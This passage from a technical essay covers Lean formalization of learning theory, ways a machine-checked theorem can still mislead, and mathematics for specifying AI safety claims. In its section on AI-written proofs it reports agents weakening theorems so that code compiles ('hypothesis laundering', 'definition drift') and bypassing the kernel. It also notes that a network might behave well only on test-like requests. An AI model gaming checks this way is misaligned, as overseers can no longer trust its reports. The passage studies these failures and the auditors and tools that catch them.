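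For networks with more trainable layers, one could use the theorem that auto-res lists for Lipschitz parameter families. In such a family, moving the parameters by a distance t changes each output by at most Lt. With n examples and p parameters in a ball of radius B, Dudley's integral gives a bound of order BL√(p/n). Even if BL is only 1, this bound is small only when there are more examples than parameters.

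Norm-based bounds avoid counting parameters. Consider a network with one hidden ReLU layer, in which the output weights have absolute values that add up to at most A, each hidden unit has a weight vector of length at most W and no bias, and inputs have length at most X. The maximum over output weights puts everything on one hidden unit, contraction removes the ReLU, and the linear bound handles the rest, so

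R̂ ≤ 2AWX/√n

For A = 10, W = X = 1 and n = 10,000, this is 0.2, however many hidden units the network has. FormalSLT contains contraction and the linear bound but does not list this theorem.

In deeper networks, the norms of the layers multiply, so twenty layers with norm 2 contribute a factor of about a million. *Learning in the Right Directions* (2026) summarizes better pen-and-paper bounds, including Bartlett and colleagues' 2017 bound, which is based on margins and spectral norms (the most a layer can stretch its input), and Golowich and colleagues' 2018 bound, which depends less on depth. None of the Lean libraries described here lists either one. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a Lean development about coding agents, uses a margin bound but assumes it instead of proving it.

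The formalization of PAC-Bayes theory is further along. FormalSLT has a theorem for infinite classes and independent data that holds simultaneously for all sample sizes of at least 2. FLT_Proofs' *PAC-Bayes Bounds* covers only finite classes and uses the average of ln(1/P(h)) for h drawn from Q, instead of the relative entropy between the distributions Q and P. If P and Q are both uniform on 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions, this average is 693, while the relative entropy is 0. In that case, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the proved bound allows a gap of 0.19. The tighter version with relative entropy, which the documentation marks as still to do, would allow 0.022.

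One can apply such a theorem to a network by adding normal noise with standard deviation s to every weight. If training moved the weights a distance r from their starting point, the relative entropy is r²/(2s²). For r = 10 and s = 0.1 it is 5,000, and the theorem then allows a gap of about 0.2 with 60,000 examples. A formal version would need to prove this formula for the network's weights and verify an estimate of the noisy network's error. Dziugaite and Roy computed useful bounds for noisy deep networks in 2017, but without a formal proof.

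### Implicit bias, double descent and very wide networks

Norm-based bounds are useful only if training finds small weights. Gradient descent sometimes finds them without an explicit penalty on large weights, an effect called implicit bias. Suppose a linear predictor with two weights has one training example, x = (1, 2) with y = 5. Every solution of w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits it. Each gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent from (0, 0) can only reach the solution (1, 2), which has the smallest Euclidean norm. Lecture notes from UBC prove more generally that if the inputs are linearly independent and a gradient method converges to a solution, that solution is the closest one to the starting point.

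For classifiers, *Watch Your Step* (2026) traces similar results from linear predictors to homogeneous networks, whose output scales by a fixed power when all weights grow together. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on linear predictors favors the largest margin. Lyu and Li proved that for homogeneous networks, any direction the weights approach satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin, which do not guarantee a maximum. None of the formal developments described here lists these theorems, although the least-squares result needs only linear algebra.

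Double descent is also missing from them. Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues describe it as a second fall in test error once a model has many more parameters than it needs to fit the data, and give a pen-and-paper proof of a bound for gradient descent on least squares. In a simple case, least squares is fitted to n examples with p standard normal inputs, using the solution with the smallest norm when several fit. Noise then adds an average error on new data of p/(n − p − 1) times the noise variance for p < n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) times for p > n + 1. With 100 examples, this factor is 1.0 at p = 50, 11 at p = 110 and 0.11 at p = 1,000. A bound that only grows with the size of the class cannot explain the second fall.

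For wide networks, there is now a formal theorem about training. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, studies networks with one hidden layer of p tanh units and an output divided by √p. The theorem concerns gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to 0. If r(t) lists the errors on the training examples at time t and y lists the labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights,

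|r(t)|² ≤ |y|² · e^(−λt/2)

The positive number λ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel matrix after it is averaged over the random starting weights. The kernel's entries are dot products between the gradients of the network's outputs on pairs of training inputs. If the weights barely move, the kernel stays almost constant and the errors shrink quickly, which in turn keeps the weights from moving much. To avoid circular reasoning, Zhu considers the first moment at which the weights could leave a small region and shows that they never reach its edge.

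With Zhu's numerical estimates of λ, the theorem requires at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ hidden units for 16 examples with eight inputs each. It also assumes fixed biases and starting weights arranged so that the initial output is 0, and it covers only the training error. At such widths the network behaves almost like a linear predictor whose features are its initial gradients. The kernel bounds in auto-res could apply to that predictor's error on new data, but extending the result to the network would also require a formal bound on the difference between the network and the predictor.

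## What a checked theorem still leaves to trust

Any estimator satisfies the linear regression theorem in *AI4SLT*, but Lean accepts the theorem because the flaw is in its statement, not its proof. A development that compiles can also mislead because one of its axioms is false or because it takes the hard part of an argument as a hypothesis.

### Axioms that are false or too strong

The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means states that √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 for all a and b that are at least 0. Suppose a developer needs it and writes it as an axiom instead of looking for the proof in Mathlib:

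```lean
axiom am_gm (a b : ℝ) : √(a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2
```

This version lacks the condition on a and b. For a = b = −1 it gives 1 ≤ −1. `#print axioms` lists `am_gm` for every theorem that uses it, but does not show that this axiom is false.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, assume a form of this inequality and other results as axioms. LeJEPA trains a network on unlabeled data to give similar outputs for related inputs, such as neighboring video frames, while keeping the outputs normally distributed. If the hidden variables behind the data, such as an object's position, are normally distributed and change in a certain random way, the best possible network recovers them up to a rotation or reflection.

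Let ρ be the correlation between a hidden variable's values in the two inputs. One can split each output into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, … of its variance. The correlation between the outputs for the two inputs is then

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

This is at most ρ, and it equals ρ only if the output is linear. With ρ = 0.95, an output that is one tenth quadratic reaches about 0.945. Lean checks the inequality and the condition for equality, but the split into parts and the factors ρ, ρ², … rest on axioms about the Hermite polynomials that define the parts.

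Those are textbook results, but other axioms are steps of the paper's own argument. One theorem bounds the squared error of a network that meets both training goals only approximately. The bound is D + (ε + D)², where D and ε measure how far the network is from meeting them. Let W be the variance of the output's nonlinear part. The Lean development assumes that the squared error equals W plus the square of a certain distance, and that this distance is at most ε + W. Proving the theorem then takes only W ≤ D and some algebra.

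In another theorem, planning with the recovered variables has the same cost as planning with the true ones, provided that rotations don't affect the costs. Under the corresponding axiom, any function has the same expected value for the recovered variables as for the rotated true ones. Applying this axiom to the costs gives the theorem almost immediately.

An appendix to the paper sorts the axioms into five categories, gives a reason for each, and explains that Lean checks the reasoning between them. The main text mentions them only as "standard background lemmas", a description that does not fit the axiom about planning. The appendix also reports that the project contains no `sorry`, but any project can avoid `sorry` by declaring each unproved statement an axiom.

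On the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) warned that each axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Some of the axioms here would be easy to remove. Mathlib already contains theorems similar to three of them, including the inequality of means, and Klindt and colleagues write that only programming work prevented them from using those theorems.

### Hypotheses that carry the argument

The next theorem has no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones:

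```lean
theorem small_true_error (trainErr trueErr a ε : ℝ)
    (fits : trainErr ≤ a)
    (generalizes : trueErr ≤ trainErr + ε) :
    trueErr ≤ a + ε := by linarith
```

The proof is one line of arithmetic. The theorem assumes, as the hypothesis `generalizes`, everything that the theorems about VC dimension and Rademacher complexity prove. `#print axioms` does not list this hypothesis because it is not an axiom. The theorem is true, but it would be misleading to describe it as a proof that a network generalizes.

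The generalization theorem in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* assumes `MarginGeneralizationBound`, a hypothesis that stands for a result Schapire and colleagues published in 1998. The paper's formalization appendix lists the theorem under a separate heading for assumed results. According to the appendix, the assumption avoids the need for a complete library on VC dimension and Rademacher complexity.

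This disclosure is clearer than the clause in the main text of the LeJEPA paper. But the appendix opens by stating that Lean checks every result with "no axiom and no sorry", and mentions the assumed hypotheses two sentences later. A reader who stopped at the first sentence would think Lean had checked the margin bound too.

It is safer to state an assumption as a hypothesis than as an axiom, because a false axiom can make every theorem in a project worthless, while a false hypothesis affects only the theorems that contain it. Anyone who later proves the margin bound can supply that proof without changing the theorem.

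However, hypotheses can contradict each other. Here `slope` stands for the derivative of a loss with one weight:

```lean
theorem vacuous (slope : ℝ → ℝ) (G : ℝ)
    (bounded : ∀ x, |slope x| ≤ G)
    (curved : ∀ x ≥ 0, slope x ≥ slope 0 + x) :
    (1 : ℝ) = 0
```

Convergence theorems often assume bounded gradients, and many assume strong convexity, which makes the slope grow steadily. No function on the whole real line has both properties. Suppose the slope stays between −G and G but rises by at least 1 per unit of x. The slope at 0 is at least −G, so at x = 2G + 1 it must be at least G + 1, which exceeds the bound. Lean therefore accepts a proof of 1 = 0 from these hypotheses. It would also accept a proof that training converges, and that theorem would look reasonable. Theorems whose hypotheses nothing satisfies are called vacuous. Rute points out that the contradictory assumptions may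 not appear in the theorem itself, because a Lean file can declare them earlier as variables.

A developer can show that a theorem's hypotheses don't contradict each other by proving that some example, called a witness, satisfies them all. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* lists witnesses for several theorems, including one about majority votes among workers who fail independently, but none for the theorem that assumes the margin bound. A witness may also be too simple to be informative. For the perceptron theorem, one labeled point is enough to prove that separable data exist, but it doesn't show whether a real dataset is separable.

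### Definitions that change the meaning

A statement can also differ from its English description because of a definition:

```lean
def trainErr (mistakes n : ℕ) : ℕ := mistakes / n

theorem fits (mistakes n : ℕ) (h : mistakes < n) :
    trainErr mistakes n = 0 := Nat.div_eq_of_lt h
```

In English, this theorem seems to state that any classifier with at least one correct answer has a training error of 0. Lean accepts it because division of natural numbers rounds down, so 99 mistakes on 100 examples give an error of 0. The theorem has no suspicious axiom or hypothesis, and a witness is easy to find. Only someone who reads the definition and knows how Lean divides natural numbers will notice the problem.

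Definitions can also contain assumptions. The majority-vote theorem in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* defines the chance of a failed vote with a formula that multiplies the workers' individual probabilities, which assumes the workers are independent. A second theorem starts from a probability distribution over all the workers, uses Mathlib to derive their independence, and proves that the formula gives the probability of a failed vote.

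Furman and colleagues disclose a similar gap. Their paper defines a tree tensor network by composing functions from the leaves to the root, while their Lean code defines it as one large sum. They explain in the paper why the two definitions agree, but did not prove it in Lean.

### When AI agents write the proofs

AI has made large formalizations much faster to write. *AI4SLT* took about 500 hours of supervised work, or about 60 lines of Lean per hour. People studied what Mathlib contained, planned the proofs and divided them into lemmas. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, then wrote the Lean proofs. The result has no `sorry` and no added axioms, but checking for these could not have revealed the flaw in the regression theorem.

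Agents that work with less supervision can weaken a theorem without anyone noticing. An agent that fails to prove a step can add the step as a hypothesis, and the code will compile. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this hypothesis laundering in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*. If the agent hides the assumption in a definition instead, they call it definition drift.

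Their project covers five main theorems from a textbook by Aad van der Vaart about estimation from large samples. It has about 80,700 lines and roughly 240 definitions. A managing agent directs seven kinds of specialist agents, all running on Claude Code with Opus 4.7. One specialist first writes the statement of every lemma, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Others fill in the proofs, and a reviewer rejects any submission that changes a statement.

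An auditor agent checks the main theorems and the project's own definitions against the textbook. For every hypothesis, it must quote the book and give the page number, or name a specific technical requirement of Lean. "Implicit in the book" does not count as a reason. If the auditor finds no basis for a hypothesis, the agents must look for a proof without it. They can ask the user to approve an exception only if there is evidence that the theorem needs the hypothesis.

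One of the five theorems gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss of any estimator. The textbook requires a bowl-shaped loss, meaning that it is symmetric and that the points where it stays below any given height form a convex set. When the agents got stuck, they added four assumptions, including that the loss grows without limit far from 0. That assumption excludes some bowl-shaped losses, such as squared error capped at 1. The code compiled, with no `sorry` and only the standard axioms. The auditor found no basis for the four assumptions, and the agents replaced the proof with one closer to the book's.

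For another theorem, the agents moved two unsupported assumptions from the statement into the definitions it uses. The assumptions no longer appeared in the statement, and the code still compiled. The auditor compared the definitions with the textbook's and rejected the change, so the agents had to rebuild the proof using a different construction.

Some additional hypotheses are legitimate. The same theorem mentions a covariance matrix, which exists only if the variances are finite. The book does not state this condition separately, and the auditor accepted it as implied.

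Wei and colleagues also use signature pinning, which saves a snapshot of the main statements and the definitions behind them so that any later change shows up in a comparison. It does not detect mistakes already in the snapshot. The auditor, a language model, also judges whether a theorem's hypotheses can all hold at once, but its judgment is weaker evidence than a Lean-checked example that satisfies them all.

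### Comparator and independent kernels

Comparator, a tool from the organization that develops Lean, automates part of this work. A person writes a challenge file containing the approved statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Another person or an AI system then submits a solution. According to Lean's documentation, any solution Comparator accepts is guaranteed to prove the same statement, use only permitted axioms and pass the kernel's checks.

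*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test of AI systems on open mathematical conjectures, describes the kinds of cheating that Comparator prevents. An agent might prove an easier statement, or it might keep the statement's wording but change a definition, as it would by replacing a real-valued training error with the rounded one above. Comparator therefore compares every definition that the statement depends on.

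An agent could also bypass the kernel, because Lean allows programs to add unchecked theorems to its working environment. Comparator prevents this by sending the entire submission through the kernel again. *AXLE* (2026) describes a faster cloud service for checking AI-written proofs. The service deliberately omits this repeat check, on the grounds that such tricks are rare in ordinary AI-generated proofs.

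Comparator's matching is exact. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), a number theory paper, reports a test in which Comparator rejected the proof because the challenge file had the constant 0.0005812 instead of 0.0005811. However, the test reused files compiled earlier outside the sandbox, so it lacked Comparator's protection against deliberate cheating, which requires a clean build.

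Comparator can also run nanoda, an independent version of the kernel written in Rust. An invalid proof, such as the July 2026 disproof of the Collatz conjecture, would then have to pass both kernels' checks. Users still have to trust the sandbox and Comparator itself.

None of this helps if the challenge file is wrong. If an AI system writes both the challenge and the solution, Comparator shows only that the two agree. The four small examples show what is left for people to do:

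| Example | Problem | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| `am_gm` | False axiom | `#print axioms`, followed by reading the axiom; Comparator, unless the user permits it |
| `small_true_error` | Hard step assumed | Reading the hypotheses |
| `vacuous` | Contradictory hypotheses | A failed search for a witness |
| `fits` | Division rounds down | Reading the definition; Comparator, if the challenge file defines the error correctly |

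### Should learning-theory papers include Lean proofs?

Furman and colleagues propose that suitable results in machine learning theory, especially self-contained ones about simple models, should come with Lean proofs. They used Claude and GPT models to formalize their two theorems about loss landscapes and checked the output with Comparator. They reviewed the statements, definitions and hypotheses themselves but did not read the generated proofs line by line.

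The work exposed a gap in their paper. One step shrinks each connection in the network to the smallest size the target function needs. If the target is always 0, that size is 0, which their definition of a network does not allow. The paper now handles this case separately. The flaw was minor, but the decision stump proof shows that such gaps can remain in textbooks for years.

Other papers predict that formal proofs will change what referees do. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) argues that referees can use the time saved on checking each step to judge whether a result is important and its proof insightful. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) similarly predicts that referees will concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim and whether the result matters, but not soon, because this change would require better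 libraries and new habits among authors, editors and referees.

The cost of writing the proofs may not be the main obstacle. Kim and colleagues used a $200-a-month ChatGPT subscription for their AI work, including the search for new methods. But systematic evidence on costs is scarce. Furman and colleagues, for example, did not keep complete records of their time, tokens or spending.

Wei and colleagues' snapshot of the statements has under 1,000 lines, little more than 1% of their code, so a referee has far less to read than the full proofs. But reviewing the statements takes scarcer skills, because the referee must know both statistics and Lean's conventions. For instance, Lean sets the integral of a non-integrable function to 0, so without a condition to exclude such functions, one of the project's central definitions would have accepted models that the textbook's definition excludes.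 An AI system can help explain the code, but it may repeat the misunderstanding that produced a wrong statement.

The proposal therefore makes most sense for theorems whose statements need few or no definitions beyond those already in Mathlib. Furman and colleagues chose their two theorems partly for this reason, and left out a corollary that depends on real algebraic geometry. If a paper needs dozens of new definitions, a referee could take longer to check them than to check the original proof.

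A general requirement for Lean proofs could also encourage authors to assume the hardest step of a difficult theorem, as `small_true_error` does, because that is the easiest way to get it through Lean. A journal that asks for Lean proofs should also ask for a challenge file that the authors have reviewed, a list of every assumed result, and a witness for each main theorem. These requests would add little work for authors who have proved what they claim, and they would show referees what to check.

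## The mathematics needed to specify how an AI system behaves

A referee can compare a formal statement with an English claim only if mathematics can express the claim. The theorems in earlier sections are about gradients, losses and error rates, while people who use an AI system mostly care about what it does. For example, a chatbot's developer might claim that "with 99% confidence, fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers to requests from distribution D are harmful."

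Let M(x, u) be the chatbot's answer to request x, where u stands for the random numbers it uses. Let H(x, a) be 1 if a is a harmful answer to x and 0 otherwise. The harm rate is

q = P(H(x, M(x, u)) = 1)

for a random request x from D and fresh random numbers u. The claim is that q is below 1/10,000. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies nearly the same quantity. ARC's *Competing with sampling* defines it as the expected value, over D, of a "catastrophe detector" applied to the model's output.

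### What 46,050 clean tests prove

Suppose the developer draws n requests independently from D, and a judge finds no harmful answer. If q were 1/10,000 or more, each test would pass with probability at most 0.9999, so all n would pass with probability at most 0.9999ⁿ. This is at most 1% if

n ≥ ln 0.01/ln 0.9999 ≈ 46,049.4

so 46,050 clean tests are enough, and 46,049 just miss.

The 99% describes the procedure, not q, which is a fixed number. If a developer tested 1,000 chatbots that each had a harm rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, about ten of them would pass.

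The proof uses no facts about the network or its training, so it works for any program, even one whose weights the tester cannot see. MLCert's theorem about holdout sets is similarly general, but it uses Hoeffding's inequality and would require about 230 million tests here. The sharper relative-entropy bound gives exactly 0.9999ⁿ when no test fails. A developer who wants to allow one harmful answer must decide this in advance and run about 66,400 tests.

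The number of tests needed grows as the permitted failure rate shrinks. A limit of one in a billion requires 4.6 billion tests without a failure, so ARC is looking for a faster method than sampling.

### Which parts of the claim have a definition

| Part of the claim | Status | What the test argument requires |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Formalized | Independent tests, with their number fixed in advance |
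| Network | Layers and some image classifiers formalized; TorchLean's developers list complete language models as not yet covered | The tested system is the one in use |
| Sampling of answers | Known, and definable with operations already in Mathlib | The settings stay the same |
| D | Formalized as "any distribution"; no definition for the requests of the future | A way to draw requests from D |
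| "Harmful" | No mathematical definition that matches what people mean | A judge |

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The program around it divides the scores by a number called the temperature, turns them into probabilities with softmax, draws a token and repeats until the answer ends. In Lean, one could write this loop with bind, the operation for random draws that depend on earlier draws. The decision stump proof also uses bind.

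Whether the claim is true can depend on the settings of this loop. Suppose an answer is harmful exactly when it begins with a certain token, and that token's score is 5 lower than the only alternative's. The token's probability is 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 67 in 10,000, at temperature 1, and 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or about 0.45 in 10,000, at temperature 0.5. With the same weights, the claim holds only at the lower temperature. A definition of M therefore has to include the temperature, along with any hidden instructions and tools that the chatbot uses.

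The developer can define D exactly, as a random pick from last month's log of requests, but the theorem then applies only to last month's requests. If no kind of request becomes more than k times as common next month, the harm rate grows by at most a factor of k, so for k = 3 the developer could compensate by running about 138,000 tests. If the developer knows only that the probability of any set of requests changes by at most one percentage point, the harm rate could rise to just over 1%, a hundred times the limit. These inequalities are easy to prove, but someone still has to justify the value of k, and no value works for requests that never occurred before. *ARC's research agenda*, an outside review from 2026, lists the input distribution that a deployed model faces as a separate part of ARC's program.

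To define harm formally, a developer could use a second network as the judge. A network with fixed weights is a well-defined function, so "harmful according to judge J" can appear in a theorem. Finding a function that agrees with people's judgment is the difficult part. In a June 2026 overview, ARC says its plan still needs a well-defined function that scores outputs, though it would accept a slow and impractical one.

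If the judge misses a random 20% of harmful answers, raising the number of clean tests from 46,050 to about 57,600 makes up for it. But if it misses every harmful answer of one kind, such as code with a well-hidden security flaw, more tests won't reveal them. False alarms also make a clean run unlikely, since a judge that wrongly flags 1 answer in 1,000 would raise about 46 of them in 46,050 tests. People can remove false alarms by reviewing the flagged answers, but they won't see the harmful answers that the judge missed.

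### Claims that tests cannot support

A developer cannot test a chatbot before training it, so a developer who wants to know in advance whether a planned training run will produce a safe one would need a theorem such as "for this architecture, this data and this optimizer, training returns a network with q below 1/10,000 in at least 99% of runs."

Tests also reveal little about the worst case. Suppose only one request leads to a harmful answer, and it has probability one in a billion under D. The claim is then true, and 46,050 tests will almost certainly miss the request, but an attacker who knows it can send it every time. For a network that already exists, one can try to prove a worst-case claim from the weights. Proving such a claim about every network that a training method might produce requires a theory of training.

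Passing every test also doesn't show that a network will behave well on inputs unlike the tests, because a network that behaves well only on requests that look like tests would pass them all. Ruling this out requires knowing what the network has learned, not just how often it answered the tests correctly.

| Mathematics | Known results | What a claim about behavior would need |
|---|---|---|
| Non-convex training with noisy gradients | Convergence for convex losses, tables, linear functions and extremely wide networks | Convergence of Adam on deep networks of ordinary size |
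| Generalization with more parameters than examples | Bounds from VC dimension, Rademacher complexity, PAC-Bayes and short descriptions | A tight bound for a full-size network without held-out data |
| Distribution shift | The harm rate grows by at most a factor of k | A justified k, or a theorem about new kinds of input |
| Transformers | Definitions and gradients of layers; training of simplified versions | Which algorithm a full-size transformer learns from given data |

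The bounds in the second row are loose because they cover so many networks at once. To make the chatbot claim about every network with a billion 16-bit parameters that passes all the tests, the union bound requires about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ tests instead of 46,050. A theory of training could reduce this number by showing that training reaches only a small share of the class.

Some theory of this kind exists on paper for transformers. Nichani and colleagues, cited in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), proved that gradient descent creates induction heads in a much simplified two-layer transformer. These heads find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) adds a theorem about the roles that a transformer's weights take on, with detailed written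 proofs. An AI system could probably translate such proofs into Lean, but the theorems would keep their simplifying assumptions.

### Vehicle and conditions on every input

When people can describe a network's task with numbers, they can specify its behavior as a condition that must hold for every input, without referring to how it was trained. Vehicle is a language for writing such conditions. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how Vehicle turns one condition into a loss for training, a query for an automatic solver and a statement for a proof assistant. It supports the proof assistants Rocq, Isabelle, Agda and Imandra.

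Let N be the network, ψ the condition, and Φ the safety property of the whole system. The proof has two parts:

ψ(N), and for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(the system with f as its controller)

The solver Marabou checks the first part. A person proves the second part in a proof assistant. This proof holds for any function f, so it does not use the network's weights.

In one example, a car drives along a straight road in a crosswind. In each time step the wind w changes by at most 1, and the car's distance from the middle of the road changes from p₀ to p = p₀ + v + w, where v is its sideways velocity. A sensor measures p with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the new reading s and the previous reading r, and returns a number that the car adds to v. The condition ψ is that whenever s and r are between −3.25 and 3.25,

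|N(s, r) + 2s − r| < 1.25

For s = 1 and r = 0.5, for example, the network must return a value between −2.75 and −0.25, which steers the car back toward the middle.

A short calculation shows why this keeps the car on the road. Write N(s, r) as −2s + r + e, where e is smaller than 1.25 in size, and write the readings as s = p + i and r = p₀ + j, where i and j are the sensor errors. Since v = p − p₀ − w, the new velocity is

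v′ = v − 2s + r + e = −p − w + (e − 2i + j)

so p + v′ + w equals e − 2i + j, which is smaller than 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2 in size. The next position is p + v′ + w plus a change in the wind of at most 1, so it is less than 3 from the middle. The next reading is then within 3.25, the condition applies again, and the argument repeats forever. If the road extends 3 units to each side, a car that starts in the middle, at rest and without wind, never leaves it. Automatic tools that analyze the network and the car together usually cover only a limited number of time steps, rarely more than a few hundred.

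Daggitt and colleagues proved this theorem in all four proof assistants. In Rocq, Marabou's result is an axiom about a function with no definition. In Isabelle, it is an assumption within a named context, which keeps it out of the global axioms. Either way, the kernel does not check the network, so users have to trust Marabou, Vehicle's compiler and whoever installs the network in the car. For Agda, Vehicle stores a hash of the network file so it can detect changes made since the solver checked it.

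Daggitt and colleagues argue that defining the network inside the proof assistant, as TorchLean does, is impractical. They count 3,500 operators in PyTorch's format and report that earlier attempts in Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra supported only three operators. TorchLean and Koonce's code handle many more than three, but the argument about size remains strong for large networks.

Another example is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. After each dose, the concentration in the blood rises to a peak and then decays. The theorem states that the total concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives. It assumes that doses are far enough apart for each to pass its peak before the next. The earlier doses can then only lose strength, so it is enough that

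current concentration + peak from the new dose ≤ safe limit

The Rocq file printed in the paper sets the limit to 30, the blood volume to 10, the absorption rate to 4.5, and the elimination rate to 3.5. Each unit of the drug then adds about 0.0415 to the concentration at its peak. At a current concentration of 20, the network may give a dose of at most about 241.

The verification command printed in the paper swaps the two rates. With the rates swapped, the same dose would produce a peak about 22% lower, so a network could pass Marabou's check and still violate the condition in the Rocq file. This may be just a misprint, but the Rocq proof could not detect such a mismatch.

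The theorem also covers only overdoses. A network that never gives any medicine satisfies it perfectly.

### Proofs from a network's mechanism

Vehicle treats the network as a black box and leaves its weights to a solver. Gross and colleagues instead use an understanding of how one trained network works to prove how well it performs. Their theorems have the form

average of f(correct answer, M(x)) over D ≥ b

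where f scores an answer. If f were 1 for harmless answers and 0 for harmful ones, and b were above 0.9999, this would be the chatbot claim without the 99% confidence.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with one attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the whole number just below it and copies the numbers it attends to. In the sequence 5, 30, 31, 9, for example, 31 gets about 77% of the attention and nearly all the rest goes to 30.

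Each proof consists of a program that computes b from the weights and a general argument that b is a valid lower bound for every network of this design. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation:

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 64⁴ inputs | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
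| Use most of the mechanism | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The proof in the second row works because attention takes a weighted average. In the sequence 5, 12, 40, 9, the 5 and the 12 together cannot move the output further from 40 than the worse of the two could alone, so the proof only needs to check sequences that contain 40, 9 and just one of 5 and 12.

To save more work, the proof in the last row bounds different parts of the network separately, which can make the overall bound much looser. For example, if y lies between 0 and 10, then y + (−y) is always 0, but adding the separate minimums of y and −y gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving whatever depends only on y into one of the two parts before taking minimums. Without this step, the guarantee in the last row falls from 70% to 35%.

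Small errors with no known pattern are a greater difficulty. A simple formula describes most of each weight matrix, leaving only these errors. If the proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way across several matrices, the estimate of their total effect is far larger than the effect in the real network, and the guarantee becomes useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors do not build up.

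*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to compare explanations of a network, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. To help automate these proofs, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) measures how strongly a network's features interact, using the features found by a crosscoder, a common interpretability tool.

Two groups have tried to prove facts about the internal workings of real language models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study which tokens an attention head attends to. Earlier research had found that two heads in GPT-2 small both look for an earlier copy of a repeated name. For one head, the method proved that tiny changes to the input would not change its main target on any of the 60 test sentences. For the other, it proved this on only one sentence. However,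 the changes tested are typically only 3–7% as large as the smallest change that replaces one token with another, so the proofs do not cover even a one-word edit. For deeper layers, the method also relies on sampled error estimates with a safety margin, which are weaker than a proof.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examine simpler networks that researchers train to imitate part of a language model and reveal its features. An auditor might read these features to decide whether a request is dangerous. In one example, a request about growing a pathogen activates features for pathogens, but after a small rewording the main features are about workplace culture. For GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff could prove only that at least 2 or 3 of the 20 most active features stay in the top 20 when someone replaces words with synonyms, though more may stay. They attribute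 the weak guarantee to the language model itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the mildest rewordings. Their method cannot yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so it starts from a separate set at each layer.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The car theorem combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a proof that connects them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for the same combination for much more powerful systems. It argues that developers of AI above some level of risk or capability should have to provide safety guarantees, as builders of critical infrastructure do.

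Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still show that it matches the world, and would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

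Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, from early 2025, answers these and other critics. The objection about size is weaker against Guaranteed Safe AI, because the verifier can check the AI system's proposals rather than its weights. For example, an AI system might suggest a schedule for a power grid, and a much simpler program could check that the schedule doesn't overload any line.

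Ammann replies that a world model only has to include everything that can happen. It may include more, so it doesn't have to be exact. The car theorem does this for the wind by covering every sequence of gusts that changes the wind by at most 1 per step, without predicting any of them. If the wind changes by 1.5, the car could end up 3.5 from the middle, where the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Ammann would therefore add a monitor that compares the model with incoming data and hands control to a safer backup when they disagree. The main controller then only needs a proof that, wherever it takes the system in the next few steps, the backup could still recover.

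The two sides disagree most about biology. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should require a proof that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replies that to show a virus cannot infect people, it is enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, but it is a far smaller task than simulating a body. It still requires reliable predictions about every pair of viral and human surface proteins, and it would not catch a DNA sequence that encodes a toxin.

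Little dispute remains about chatbots. Ammann writes that "formally specifying safety seems intractable in this context" because natural language is so open-ended. Ammann recommends the approach for areas that science describes well and that do not depend on what individual people do, such as power grids and supply chains.

If an AI system is too dangerous to talk to freely, Ammann suggests giving it only problems for which it can prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer exists. It can then only give that answer or decline, so it has no room to hide a message or manipulate the reader. But most useful tasks, such as writing a program, have many correct answers. A commenter on Ammann's post asked what share of economically valuable work would qualify, and how anyone could model human psychology conservatively or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. Another commenter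 called it "risible" to expect proofs of any non-trivial safety property. Someone replied to that comment, conceding much of the criticism but defending one use, verifying ordinary software to make it harder to attack.

### What cheap proofs would change

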